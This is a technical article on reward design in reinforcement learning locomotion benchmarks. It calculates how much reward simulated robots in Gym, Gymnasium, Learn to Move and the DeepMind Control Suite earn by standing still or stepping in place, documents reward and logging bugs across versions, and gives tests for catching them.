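As on Humanoid, points beyond the full bonus must come from distance. Every 20 points above 1,000 on Ant require at least a metre of travel, and more if the ant incurred control costs. The table applies this to scores from Mania and colleagues after ten million training steps, and from *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues, 2023) after one million. It covers Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and three other widely used algorithms: Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC).

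| Method | Source | Return | Difference from 1,000 | Least distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Mania and colleagues | about 0 | −1,000 | none implied |
| DDPG | Mania and colleagues | about 200 | −800 | none implied |
| DDPG | Raffin and colleagues | 265 | −735 | none implied |
| PPO | Raffin and colleagues | 796 | −204 | none implied |
| Preset rhythm | Raffin and colleagues | 1,235 | +235 | 12 m |
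| Random search | Mania and colleagues | 2,072 | +1,072 | 54 m |
| SAC | Mania and colleagues | about 2,500 | +1,500 | 75 m |
| SAC | Raffin and colleagues | 4,514 | +3,514 | 176 m |

Mania and colleagues estimated the values from another paper's graphs, but an error of a few dozen points would not change the conclusion. If the calculated floor is right, TRPO and DDPG would have scored far better by switching off the motors.

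A motionless ant would have scored about 1,000, so an ant that averages zero must be doing something else. It may be ending its episodes early, losing its whole bonus to control costs, or even walking. An ant that moves at 1 metre per second with actions of size 0.7 loses 1.96 points a step to control costs. Over a full episode, it travels 50 metres and scores 40 points.

Scores a little below 1,000 may come from idling. PPO's 796 could come from an ant that stays in place with leftover noise of about 0.23 on each action, or from one that walks and sometimes falls. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports 1,584 for PPO on the same version of the task, a score that requires movement, so 796 isn't necessarily typical of the algorithm.

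The floor is also useful on HalfCheetah, where standing still scores zero. Mania and colleagues estimated from published graphs that, after one million steps, TRPO scored about 0 and the cross-entropy method, a simple search over policies, scored about −400. TRPO was therefore doing no better than a motionless cheetah, and the cross-entropy method was doing worse. In a longer comparison of ten million steps, TRPO reached about 1,800.

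Rescaled scores can hide how much reward an agent can get without going anywhere. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* rescales returns so that a random policy gets 0 and a reference score, which it calls optimal, gets 1. On that scale, a motionless cheetah would get 0.03 and a motionless ant 0.27. For Humanoid, the random score is 120 and the "optimal" score is 5,165, so a humanoid that only stands would get between 0.91 and 0.97. A reader who saw such a score would reasonably assume that the robot had nearly mastered running.

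### Running the zero-action test

The zero-action test measures the baseline return from doing nothing, and it requires no training. The researcher loads the task with the same settings used for the learner, sends zero for every action at every step, and adds up the rewards until the episode ends.

One episode isn't enough, because Ant and HalfCheetah start each episode with small random changes to the robot's position and velocity. Mania and colleagues averaged their trained policies' rewards over a hundred episodes. Running the same number here would take at most 100,000 simulation steps, a tenth of a short training run. If all hundred episodes reach the time limit, the true share that end early is probably below 3%.

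The researcher should report the average return and its range, the share of episodes that reached the time limit, and the average distance travelled. The reward terms that Gymnasium returns show how much of the floor comes from the bonus. A second set of episodes with uniformly random actions gives the usual random score. Doing nothing should score higher than random actions on both Ant and HalfCheetah, so a learner that beats the random score may only have learned to keep still.

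This works as described only if a zero action means zero torque. In a task where the action sets a target angle for each joint, a zero action commands a particular pose, and the motors may exert a lot of torque to hold it. That is still a useful baseline, but the researcher should also try other fixed poses, since the robot may stand better in one of them.

### Robots that can't stand without help

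The test fails on Humanoid because a humanoid with no torque at its joints collapses. If it took a second to fall, it would collect about 335 points, and using that as the idle score would set the floor more than 4,000 points too low. The random score of 120 is even less useful because it corresponds to about 24 steps, or a third of a second.

A proper floor for such a robot requires a controller trained to stand. The simplest way to get one is to set the forward-speed weight to zero, keep the alive bonus and penalties during training, and then score the resulting policy with the standard reward. For Humanoid, the score should be between 4,728 and 5,000 before contact costs.

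This baseline is less reliable than the zero-action test because training can fail. A controller that wobbles and falls halfway through the episode would set the floor too low. The researcher should therefore train several controllers, report how long each stays up, and use the best. Even then, a better standing policy may exist, so a learner that barely beats the floor may still be getting its score from standing.

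### A baseline that moves without sensing

Raffin and colleagues' preset rhythm is a different sort of baseline. It is an open-loop controller, meaning that it plans its movements in advance and does not adjust them to what the robot is doing. Each joint follows

target angle = a × sin(θ(t) + φ) + b

where a is the size of the swing, φ its timing relative to the other joints and b its midpoint. The phase θ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative. A search program tunes these numbers, about a dozen per robot, using only the return of each episode. A simple controller then turns the target angles into torques. It does read the joints' actual angles and speeds, so the system isn't completely blind.

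On HalfCheetah, the preset rhythm scored 2,400, ahead of PPO at 1,770 but far behind SAC at 10,538. A motionless cheetah scores zero, so scoring 2,400 requires running at least 120 metres. On Ant, the rhythm scored 1,235, only 235 points above the calculated floor for doing nothing. SAC scored 4,514, which is less than four times as high, but its margin over that floor is 15 times as large.

The two baselines are most useful together. A policy that beats zero action on Ant has moved, and one that also beats the preset rhythm has done something that a fixed pattern of leg movements did not achieve with that much tuning. When Raffin and colleagues tripled the training budget, the rhythm's score on Ant rose to 2,130, so the amount of tuning matters. They did not test Humanoid, and they acknowledge that open-loop control can't recover from a fall, so it is unlikely to replace a trained standing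 controller there.

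## Reward errors found in the Gym and Gymnasium code

The idle scores calculated for Humanoid and Ant are right only if the code computes the reward that the documentation describes. For several years, the two differed slightly. Some errors changed the reward, while others affected only the figures researchers use to check it.

The tasks have gone through six versions, and each task's name includes its version number, as in Ant-v2. Version 1 raised the time limit of the robot tasks to 1,000 steps. Versions 2 and 3 followed in 2018, according to the Farama Foundation's announcement of version 5. Version 3 let users change the reward weights. Version 4 moved the tasks to a new MuJoCo library, and version 5, released with Gymnasium 1.0.0, corrected the errors described here.

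### One bonus too many

According to the foundation, the code before version 5 gave the alive bonus on every step, even if the robot was unhealthy (outside the permitted posture). In normal use, the error was much smaller than it would be if a fallen robot could lie on the floor collecting points.

The code for Hopper-v3, which the Farama Foundation inherited from OpenAI, gives the bonus if either of two conditions holds. One is that termination is switched on, which is the default. The hopper therefore gets the bonus on every step, including the one on which it falls. Since the episode ends there, it receives one bonus too many. Older Walker2d code has the same effect because it adds the bonus unconditionally. The excess is 1 point per fall on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, and 5 points on Humanoid.

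With termination off, the bonus depends only on the other condition. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page describes the bonus as a reward for each step on which the robot is healthy. If the other condition is that health check, as the page implies, a fallen hopper received no bonus and its reward was not too high.

If a researcher left termination on but ignored the end-of-episode signal, perhaps to make all episodes the same length, a fallen robot could still collect the bonus for a whole episode. A humanoid that fell in the first second would then earn about 5,000 points, as much as one that stood. Switching termination off in the task's settings avoids this, but the older Walker2d code has no such setting.

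In normal use, the extra bonus barely affects the choice between standing and walking. The break-even formula for Humanoid credited the walker with a bonus on the step of its fall, as the old code did. Without that bonus, walking is worth more than standing when

p < (1 − γ)d / b

The only change is that γ no longer appears in the denominator. At 1 metre per second and γ = 0.99, the walker now has to last 400 steps on average instead of 396.

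The foundation nevertheless says that the correction led to faster learning. Its announcement gives no figure and refers readers to a GitHub issue, a public bug report, for details. A plausible reason for the faster learning is that the old code rewarded the step of the fall like any other. The learner could discover that falling was bad only by estimating the future reward it had lost, and such estimates are poor early in training. The corrected code lowers the reward on the step of the fall itself.

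Other libraries handle the last step differently. Jiminy, a library for simulating robots, gives 1 point per step and 0 in the terminal state. In MushroomRL, a reinforcement learning library with its own version of Ant, *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.ant* gives the bonus only if termination is on and the ant is healthy. This removes the extra reward on the last step but creates a new problem. With termination off, even a healthy ant gets no bonus, so its idle score would fall from about 1,000 to zero.

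| Code | Healthy, termination on | Fallen, termination on | Healthy, termination off | Fallen, termination off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-v3 | bonus | bonus | bonus | none |
| MushroomRL's Ant | bonus | none | none | none |
| Gymnasium, version 5 | bonus | none | bonus | none |

### Contact forces that were always zero

The contact cost could disappear from the reward, depending on the installed version of MuJoCo. A user reported the cause in 2019 in the GitHub issue *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*. The last 84 of the 111 numbers in the ant's observation should have held the contact forces, but they were always zero. The user reasoned that an ant touching the ground should register some force. Another user found the same fault on Humanoid under MuJoCo 2.0 and pointed out that the reward differed too, because both tasks compute the contact cost from these forces.

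Gym's maintainers chose to stay with the older simulator. One participant asked whether the published results could still be trusted. Another answered that comparing scores across MuJoCo versions was pointless, but that comparing methods on the same version was still valid. The first participant still worried that one algorithm might beat another under MuJoCo 2.0 and lose to it under 1.5. Both points are reasonable, since a fair comparison under the faulty version shows which method did better on that version, but the order might change on another.

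In a later issue, *Observation in Humanoid/Ant-v2*, a user argued that the contact forces should not change with the software version because they are part of the reward. *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2* (JamesKCS, 2022) reported 10 million random steps without a non-zero reading. Earlier replies had recommended downgrading, but the installation instructions told users to install MuJoCo 2.1.

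JamesKCS recorded the lowest and highest value of every number in the observation while the ant moved at random. Under MuJoCo 2.1, all 84 force readings stayed at zero. Under MuJoCo 1.5, 54 of them reached 1, the value at which the code clips them.

On Ant, the missing cost was small. If all 54 readings had stayed at the limit for a whole 1,000-step episode, the ant would have lost 0.0005 × 54 × 1,000 = 27 points. The missing cost could matter more on Humanoid, where the forces are not clipped in this way. Suppose a running humanoid hits the ground with 2,000 newtons on every tenth step. Each impact should subtract 2 points, so without the cost the robot's reward would be 200 points too high per episode.

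Version 4 made the contact forces available again on Ant but left them off by default because, according to the *0.24.0* release notes on Gym's GitHub, switching them on had produced significantly worse performance. However, the option also subtracted the contact cost from the reward, so the scores being compared came from two different reward functions. Andreas Kallinteris, later a co-author of *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024), pointed out the mistake in the discussion *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*, copied on Lightrun. In December 2022 a maintainer agreed that the original justification was wrong.

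Clipping limits the penalty to 39 points an episode, so subtracting it can't by itself explain a larger difference. If the gap was wider than that, the 84 extra inputs may have slowed learning, or the penalty may have led the ants to a different gait. The experiment changed the observation and the reward together, so its results can't separate these effects.

In Humanoid-v4, the contact cost was always zero, and there was no option to restore it. Version 5 brought back the cost and its settings, with the same defaults as version 3.

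| Version | Bonus on the step of the fall | Ant's contact cost | Humanoid's contact cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3, MuJoCo before 2.0 | yes | included | included |
| 2 and 3, MuJoCo 2.0 or later | yes | always zero | always zero |
| 4 | yes | off by default | always zero |
| 5 | no | included | included |

### Which scores can be compared

The Farama Foundation says that versions 2 and 3 give identical training performance with the same settings. It considers scores from these versions comparable with version 4 scores except on Ant and the humanoid tasks. Version 5 differs from version 4 on most tasks, though HalfCheetah behaves identically in both.

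Some of the differences between versions don't involve the reward, so a researcher who compared only the reward formulas would miss them. In Walker2d, for example, one foot had a friction of 0.9 and the other 1.9 until version 5 set both to 1.9.

The version number in a task's name is also not enough to identify the reward, since Ant-v2 had a contact cost under one version of MuJoCo and none under another. The Farama Foundation issues a new number when it corrects a task's behaviour. Its *Gymnasium Release Notes* (2026), for instance, give the Taxi task a new version because its rainy-weather setting had not worked as documented. But the number doesn't show which version of MuJoCo the researcher installed. A paper should therefore state the versions of Gymnasium and MuJoCo and any settings that differ from the defaults.

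### Logs that gave the wrong numbers

Gymnasium returns the separate reward terms in a set of extra values called info. Some of these values were wrong, so they could mislead anyone using them to check the reward.

According to the Farama Foundation, the field for Ant's control cost sometimes contained the contact cost. For an ant moving at random, the control cost is more than 30 times the largest possible contact cost. Someone investigating why an ant stood still could therefore have concluded from the log that the control cost was negligible.

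The version 5 announcement also lists a control-cost field that left out the weight. With a weight of 0.1, the log would show a penalty ten times larger than the learner received. Neither of these logging errors changed the reward.

The position fields were one simulation step behind. An ant running at 4 metres per second covers 4 centimetres in that time, so the lag hardly affects the distance measured over a whole episode. But a test that recalculates the speed reward at each step will be slightly off whenever the robot speeds up or slows down.

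Corrections can also cause logging errors. Version 5 renamed several of Humanoid's fields. For example, "reward_alive" became "reward_survive". A program that looks for the old name and records zero when it is missing will wrongly report that the robot received no bonus.

Some older versions returned too little to check. Hopper-v3 gave only the position and speed, with no reward terms, but a researcher could still work out the reward by hand. In one recorded step, a hopper moved backwards at 0.009875 metres per second and applied torques of 0, 0 and −1. With a bonus of 1, a speed weight of 1 and a control weight of 0.001, the reward should be

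1 − 0.009875 − 0.001 × (0² + 0² + 1²) = 0.989125

The code returned 0.989125, so it was correct for that step. A single upright step says nothing about what happens when the hopper falls.

### Testing the reward code

The first test is to add up the logged terms at every step and compare the total with the reward. This would expose a missing weight, or a control-cost field holding the contact cost, as long as no other field offset the error. It would not find an error in the reward itself. On Humanoid-v4, for example, the contact cost was zero in both the log and the reward, so the totals agreed.

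The researcher has to force each reward term to change to find such errors. Doubling every action from the same starting state should make the control cost four times larger. Moving the robot forwards should earn a positive speed reward, and moving it backwards a negative one. The contact cost should be zero in mid-air and rise when the robot lands. Checking exact values where possible also reveals a wrong weight. For example, setting all eight of Ant's actions to 1 should give a control cost of exactly 4.

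Forcing a term also helps when the documentation is unclear. The Farama Foundation's Humanoid page gives two versions of the limit on the contact cost. The list of settings applies the limit of 10 to the cost itself, so a hard impact can subtract up to 10 points. The formula applies it to the squared force before multiplying by the weight, so no impact could subtract more than 0.000005 points. Dropping the robot from a height would show which is right. The older Hopper page has a plainer mistake in its formula, which subtracts the later position from the earlier one. This would penalize forward hops, although the next sentence correctly describes their reward as positive.

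The alive bonus needs testing with the robot in a healthy pose and in an unhealthy one, each with termination on and off. The old Hopper code would fail with the robot unhealthy and termination on, and MushroomRL's Ant would fail with the robot healthy and termination off. The tasks' set_state function can put the robot in any position. For Ant's unhealthy pose, a height of 1.5 metres works well because it is above the permitted range and keeps the body clear of the floor. The ant falls only about a centimetre in one time step, so it is still unhealthy when the code checks.

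The following pseudocode applies these tests to Ant. Penalties appear as negative numbers, and "equals" allows for rounding errors.

```
load Ant with the settings used for training

# The terms must add up to the reward
for 1,000 random actions:
    reward, terms = step(action)
    check: sum(terms) equals reward

# Each term must respond to its cause
for size in 0, 0.5, 1:
    restore the same saved state
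    terms = step(all eight actions = size)
    check: control term equals -0.5 * 8 * size^2

place the ant in mid-air, moving forwards; step once
check: speed term > 0 and contact term equals 0
place the ant in mid-air, moving backwards; step once
check: speed term < 0
let the ant drop to the floor
check: contact term < 0 on landing

# The bonus must depend only on the ant's health
for termination in on, off:
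    place the ant at 0.75 m; step once
    check: bonus equals 1
    place the ant at 1.5 m; step once
    check: bonus equals 0

# Doing nothing must score what it scored before
run 100 episodes with zero actions
compare the average return and length with the saved values
```

The researcher should repeat the last test after every change of Gymnasium, MuJoCo or the task's settings, and compare average results. Individual episodes may not match exactly, because MuJoCo versions can perform the same arithmetic in a different order. On Ant, moving from version 4 to version 5 should lower the idle score by at most 39 points, which is the most the contact cost can subtract. A larger drop would mean something else has changed, and the researcher could check the average episode length to see whether the ant had started to lose its bonus by ending episodes early.

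## The Learn to Move competition, whose reward a participant found could be earned without walking

Code tests like those for Ant check whether a program computes each reward term correctly, but correct terms can still add up to a good score for a robot that stays in place. In the 2019 Learn to Move competition, a participant found this problem by printing the reward terms for a simulated human that took one step on the spot.

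Learn to Move was a yearly contest at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, from 2017 to 2019. The third edition, Walk Around, ran from 6 June to 29 November 2019 and attracted 323 teams, according to the organisers' paper, *Deep reinforcement learning for modeling human locomotion control in neuromechanical simulation* (Song, Kidziński and colleagues, 2021). Each team had to write a controller for a simulated human body with 11 muscles in each leg. The contest software, osim-rl, connects the biomechanics simulator OpenSim to reinforcement learning tools.

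Every 0.01 seconds, the controller set a level between 0 and 1 for each muscle. It received 97 numbers describing the body, along with a map of the speed and direction in which the body should move at each point of an 11-by-11 grid around it. The trial ended if the pelvis dropped below 0.6 metres, according to *Sample Efficient Ensemble Learning with Catalyst.RL* (Kolesnikov and Khrulkov, 2020).

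AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, lists two rounds on its page *NeurIPS 2019*, with the top 50 teams from Round 1 advancing to Round 2. Bach, Melnik and colleagues report in *Learn to Move Through a Combination of Policy Gradient Algorithms* that trials lasted up to 1,000 steps (10 seconds) in Round 1 and 2,500 steps (25 seconds) in Round 2. The organisers ranked controllers by their average return over five trials with different maps.

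### A footstep bonus that grew with time

Akimov (2019), in *Distributed Soft Actor-Critic with Multivariate Reward Representation and Knowledge Distillation*, gives the Round 1 reward in this form:

return = alive bonuses + sum over footsteps of (w₁ × duration − w₂ × velocity cost − w₃ × effort cost)

Song and colleagues give an alive bonus of 0.1 per step and weights of 10, 3 and 1 for the final version of the reward. The published accounts list no separate weights for Round 1, so the Round 1 calculations below assume that the weights stayed the same. However, AIcrowd's update log includes an unexplained fix to a "success reward" in August.

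A new footstep begins when the other foot touches the ground, according to *NeurIPS Learn to Move Competition* (2019), a participant's account of the contest. Bach and colleagues also mention a minimum distance, but no term in their formula measures it. The velocity cost is the distance between where the pelvis ended up after the footstep and where the target velocities would have taken it. It depends on the average velocity, so the body can speed up and slow down within a stride, as people do. The effort cost is the sum of squared muscle activations over time.

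A fixed bonus for each footstep would have favoured tiny, rapid steps, so Song and colleagues scaled the bonus by the footstep's duration to avoid favouring either many small footsteps or a few large ones. But the durations of successive footsteps add up to the time elapsed, so the total bonus hardly depends on how the body steps. With a weight of 10, each 0.01 seconds earns 0.1 points, the same as the alive bonus, so the footstep bonus was in effect a second alive bonus, added whenever a footstep ended.

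The organisers gave the footstep bonus a large weight so that every footstep gained more points than it lost. If footsteps lost points overall, a learner would do best never to finish one. But the large weight also rewarded stepping on the spot. The velocity cost, meant to prevent this, was too small at 3 points a metre. With a target speed of 1 metre per second, a body that stayed in place lost 3 points a second to the velocity cost and gained 20 from the two bonuses.

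### What the participant reported in issue 201

The participant, who used the name luckeciano, raised the problem in osim-rl's GitHub issue 201, *Is this reward function good for competition evaluation?* He argued that a controller could earn the positive rewards by stepping on the spot, or by making one footstep last the whole trial. He thought the penalties would be very small, because this took little effort and the target velocity at the starting position was zero. He suggested adding a term that rewards movement.

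Seungmoon Song, one of the organisers, asked luckeciano how he had obtained a target velocity of zero. luckeciano withdrew that claim, explaining that he had seen a point on the map and overlooked the arrow there. But the footstep reward components he had printed still supported his main argument. In one test, a single footstep earned 47 points and lost only about 10 to effort and velocity deviation. He warned that the top submissions might not walk at all and asked the organisers to change at least the weights. Song thanked him for the clarification and the suggestion.

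This was one participant's test, and he didn't report the target speed or how long the footstep lasted. It's also unclear from his wording whether the 47 points were counted before or after the loss. The body kept about 79% of the bonus if they were counted before the loss, and about 82% if they were counted after.

If 47 was the bonus before penalties and the weight was 10, the footstep lasted 4.7 seconds. A loss of 10 points over that time implies a target speed of at most about 0.7 metres per second. A faster target would have increased the penalties for the same behaviour, but the bonus would still have exceeded them at any ordinary walking speed.

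### What standing could earn in Round 1

The formula gives these returns for a full 10-second trial with a constant target speed of 1 metre per second, before effort costs:

| Behaviour | Alive bonus | Footstep bonus | Velocity cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands without finishing a footstep | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Makes one footstep on the spot last the whole trial | 100 | 100 | −30 | 170 |
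| Steps on the spot twice a second | 100 | 100 | −30 | 170 |
| Follows the target perfectly | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Follows the target perfectly, then falls after 5 seconds | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

Stepping on the spot earns 85% of the maximum. A perfect walker has to stay upright for 8.5 of the 10 seconds to match that, and a real walker would need longer if walking took more effort. The one long footstep must end before the trial does, because the body receives the bonus only when the footstep is complete.

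A case in another thread, *questions about evaluation set up*, is consistent with this rule. A participant reported that his controller scored 5 points in 52 steps. Song replied that the body must have fallen after 0.52 seconds and that the score seemed about right. The alive bonus alone comes to 5.2 points, so the unfinished footstep apparently earned nothing.

Keeping the body standing took little skill. In the forum post *Constant baseline solution ~60 reward*, a participant described setting every muscle to a fixed level and adjusting the levels by hand until the body stood for as long as possible. This took him about an hour and scored about 60 points, equal to the alive bonus for six seconds.

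His settings also suggest an effort penalty of roughly 2.7 points a second, which is the sum of the squared muscle activations if they matched the levels he set. A body that could hold this pose for ten seconds and complete a footstep at the end would score about 143 points at a target speed of 1 metre per second. Akimov's Round 1 agent, which he had trained to follow the targets, scored about 165.

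### A learner that tapped one foot

Akimov's agents "refused to move" early in training, so he added a bonus for pelvis speed. He also trained the agent in two stages, first to move quickly in any direction and then to follow the targets.

During the first stage, he compared two versions of the critic, the network that estimates future reward. One version estimated the reward from each term separately, and the other estimated only the total. The agent trained with only the total spent the first 30 hours standing with minimal effort and taking small steps with its right foot. Its score dropped when it began to learn to move. The agent trained with separate estimates began learning to move from the start.

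The foot-tapping closely resembles what luckeciano had predicted, but it doesn't show how well the original velocity cost worked, because Akimov had switched that cost off for this stage. His training reward also included other terms, including the speed bonus, so the result does show that a learner could settle on tapping a foot even when moving earned extra reward.

The winning team, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2019), first trained the body to run very fast and then gradually lowered the speed, as described in *Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-based Value Expansion*. They did this because few gaits work at high speed, whereas agents trained directly to walk slowly tended to jump or stagger. A fast target also increases the penalty for standing still under the competition's formula. With a target of 4 metres per second, the velocity penalty alone is 12 points a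 second, more than the footstep bonus.

### The bonus for reaching a target

For Round 2, the organisers kept the alive and footstep terms and added a bonus for reaching a target location. The body earned 500 points if it came within 0.3 metres of the target and stayed there for two to four seconds. A new target then appeared, worth another 500. The maximum return was 1,500, made up of 250 from the alive bonus, 250 from footsteps and 1,000 from the two targets.

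Stepping on the spot became much less attractive by comparison. At a target speed of 1 metre per second, it would earn 425 points over 25 seconds before effort penalties, or 28% of the maximum. The new term also matched luckeciano's suggestion to reward movement, but the organisers' paper and contest page don't mention his issue, so it's unclear whether his suggestion prompted the change.

To earn the target bonus, agents had to stand still at the target. Akimov's agent could approach a target but had never received a reward for staying there, and it needed another 160 hours of training to learn to stay. *NeurIPS Learn to Move Competition* is by a participant who finished third in Round 1 but could not get his agent to stop properly at the target. He finished sixth in Round 2.

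### Whether the top entries walked

Since the alive and footstep bonuses together can't exceed 500 points, anything above that in Round 2 must come from reaching targets. Each entry had five trials with two targets, which gives a minimum number of targets reached:

| Place | Average return | Least number of targets reached, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 | 10 |
| 2 | 1,347 | 9 |
| 3 | 1,304 | 9 |
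| 4 | 285 | none implied |
| 5 | 239 | none implied |
| 6 | 103 | none implied |

Song and colleagues' description agrees with these figures. The top three bodies all solved the task. The winner turned to face the target, walked to it with a fairly natural gait and stopped there. It could turn 180 degrees in a single step. The bodies in second and third place did not walk much like people. They moved towards the target gradually, often with side steps.

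The lower scores are harder to interpret. The hand-tuned pose would have scored close to the eighth-place entry, which got about 62 points. Bach and colleagues, who came fourth, ran 50 trials with each of three trained agents. The agents averaged 355 points and 2,070 steps, so about 207 points came from the alive bonus. The rest came from footsteps and, in some trials, from reaching the first target. No agent reached both targets in one trial.

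The same test included TD3, one of the two algorithms that Bach and colleagues' method combines. TD3 alone averaged 25.6 points over 259 steps. The alive bonus for that many steps is 25.9 points, so the footstep terms lowered the total by about 0.3. Bach and colleagues confirm that these agents didn't walk and that every trial ended in a fall.

We don't know whether any team reached Round 2 without walking. The published accounts do not describe how the 50 qualifying entries moved in Round 1, and we can't tell from the scores, because a body stepping on the spot could earn almost as much as one that followed the target.

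### Checking the reward before the contest opens

The organisers could have found the problem before the contest by applying the formula to a few idle behaviours. They didn't need a trained controller, because the calculations in the table above use only the weights, a target speed and the length of the trial. If stepping on the spot earns 85% of the maximum, the organisers need to increase the velocity penalty or reward something that a stationary body cannot do.

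The researcher can then check the assumptions behind the calculation in simulation, by running one controller that stands, another that steps on the spot and a third that takes one long step, and printing every reward component for each. The separate components mattered in luckeciano's exchange with Song. He had concluded from the map that the velocity cost was zero, but the printed values showed that it was working and was too small, so the organisers had to look at its weight rather than search for a bug.

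Outsiders can think of behaviours that the designers missed. The organisers had already considered how the length of a footstep might affect the score, and their solution helped create the exploit luckeciano found. But competitors have a reason to keep an exploit secret, since it could win them the contest. A separate prize for the highest score without walking would give them a reason to report it.

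The organisers asked for comments on the Round 2 reward on 6 October, eight days before the round was due to begin, when Song posted a forum thread with links to the new rules. AIcrowd's list of forum topics shows no replies. The lack of replies is weak evidence that the reward was sound, because participants may not have had time to test it. Reviewers should therefore get working code and enough time to train a controller, and the review should finish before any scores count. In Learn to Move, the new reward arrived too late to affect who qualified from Round 1.

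## The DeepMind Control Suite and HumanoidBench, which multiply standing by moving

The organisers of Learn to Move discouraged stepping on the spot by adding a large bonus for reaching a target. A designer can also multiply the reward for standing by the reward for moving, so that a robot that does only one of them earns little. The DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks that uses the same physics engine as Gym's locomotion tasks, does this for walking and running.

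*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) keeps the reward for each step between 0 and 1 in all but one group of tasks. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, even if the robot falls, so a policy that does its task well scores close to 1,000, whether the task is hopping or swimming. Averaging or multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 gives a result in the same range, so designers can combine several requirements without changing the scale. Because no step has a negative reward, a robot would gain nothing by ending its episode early even if it could.

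### The tolerance function

The DeepMind Control Suite builds most of its rewards with a function named tolerance, which turns a measurement such as height or speed into a score between 0 and 1. The designer chooses a target range, a margin and the score at the margin. A measurement inside the range scores 1. Outside the range, the score falls with distance and reaches the chosen score when the distance equals the margin.

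The designer also chooses the shape of the curve. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.utils.rewards.common*, part of a library of simulated robot tasks, contains a modified copy of the function. By default it uses a bell curve with a value of 0.1 at the margin, so a measurement at distance d from the range, with margin m, scores

0.1^((d/m)²)

The usual alternative is a straight line that reaches zero at the margin, which gives 1 − d/m.

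### The reward for a walking humanoid

ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid* adapts the suite's humanoid tasks and shows how four factors score the robot:

| Factor | Full credit | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Head height | 1.4 m or higher | 0.83 at 1.3 m, 0.1 at 1.05 m |
| Upright torso | within about 26 degrees of vertical | falls steadily to 0 when the torso is upside down |
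| Small control | no effort | 0.8 with every joint at full strength |
| Speed | 1 m/s or faster | falls steadily to 0 at a standstill |

The reward is the product of all four factors. A humanoid on the floor with its head at 0.3 metres gets a height factor of about one ten-billionth, so it earns practically nothing, however fast it crawls. Effort matters much less, since the random movements that lose an ant 1.33 points a step in Gym would reduce this humanoid's reward by under 7%.

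With these factors alone, a robot standing still would also earn nothing. However, the suite's own version appears to soften the speed factor to

(5 × move + 1) / 6

where "move" is the speed score from the table. ManiSkill's humanoid code lacks this step, but it appears in code for a two-dimensional stickman on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and software. The stickman code carries the Control Suite's copyright notice and multiplies a posture reward by exactly this expression. To confirm the factor in any installed version, a researcher can place the humanoid upright and motionless and read the reward for one step. It should be about 0.17 with the softened factor and zero without it.

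With the softened factor, a humanoid that stands still scores between 133 and 167 out of 1,000 in an episode. It earns 167, or one sixth of a point per step, if standing takes no effort, and would earn 133 if standing took full strength at every joint.

### Why a designer would pay for standing at all

The remainder of one sixth probably exists to help the robot learn to stand before it can walk, much as an alive bonus does. If the speed factor were zero at a standstill, a robot that had learned to balance would earn no more than one lying on the floor. With the remainder, the robot earns more as soon as it raises its head or straightens its torso.

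The reward that remains for standing still is much less of a trap than Humanoid's bonus in Gym because walking multiplies it by six. The break-even formula for Humanoid shows the difference. The table ignores effort and compares a robot that stands safely with one that moves at 1 metre per second and stays down if it falls.

| Task | Standing, as a share of the moving robot's reward per step | Average steps before a fall at which moving breaks even, γ = 0.99 | Steps needed to match a full episode of standing |
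|---|---|---|---|
| Gym's Humanoid | 80% | 396 | 800 |
| Control Suite walk, with the remainder | 17% | 20 | 167 |
| Control Suite run, with the remainder | 67% | 198 | 667 |

On the walking task, a robot that falls every 20 steps still scores higher than one that never moves. The running task gives less reward for slow movement because its target is 10 metres per second, close to the average speed of the best 100-metre sprinters. A humanoid moving at 1 metre per second gets a tenth of the speed score and earns 0.25 per step, compared with 0.17 for standing. A learner could therefore get stuck standing on the running task, even though both tasks use the same formula.

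On the walking task, unlike on Ant, the reward's effort term can't make standing still the best option. Even if moving took full effort and standing took none, the robot would get more reward by moving at any speed above 0.05 metres per second.

The suite's humanoid can also earn speed reward without going anywhere. Tassa and colleagues accept running backwards or sideways as a solution, and ManiSkill's version of the original speed term measures how fast the centre of mass moves horizontally in any direction. A robot that sways 5 centimetres to each side once a second has an average speed of 0.2 metres per second. It would score about 333 points, twice the score for standing still. This is a calculation, not a documented exploit, but it means that a score of 300 on the walking task doesn't prove that the humanoid took a step. Measuring how far it ended up from its starting point would show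 whether it went anywhere.

### Copies that kept or changed the product

Other designers have adopted the same approach. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) keeps rewards between 0 and 1 across 55 test tasks. The game-engine company Unity first rewarded its simulated walker with a sum of small amounts for speed, direction and head height, then switched to a product.

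Multiplying many reward factors can make learning harder. MotrixLab's *3D Humanoid Robot* multiplies posture, speed and energy by five further factors for the robot's gait. A robot that scored 0.5 on all eight would earn only 0.004 points per step. Improving one factor while the others stayed low would add little, so a promising attempt and a hopeless one might earn almost the same reward.

ManiSkill put the alive bonus back. Its active walking task computes the product, adds 1 and halves the result, so a standing robot earns half a point per step, or 500 out of 1,000. A robot that walks perfectly but falls before the halfway point scores less than that. The running task drops the product and uses Gym's Humanoid formula, including the bonus of 5, but divides everything by ten. Both tasks end when the robot falls. The code credits the suite at the top, so a reader who didn't check the reward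 functions could easily assume that standing earns as little as it does in the original.

### What standing earns in HumanoidBench

*HumanoidBench* applies the suite's design to a more complicated robot, a model of the Unitree H1 with two dexterous hands. It has 12 locomotion tasks and 15 manipulation tasks. In the locomotion tasks, the learner controls 61 joints and fingers 50 times a second for up to 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds.

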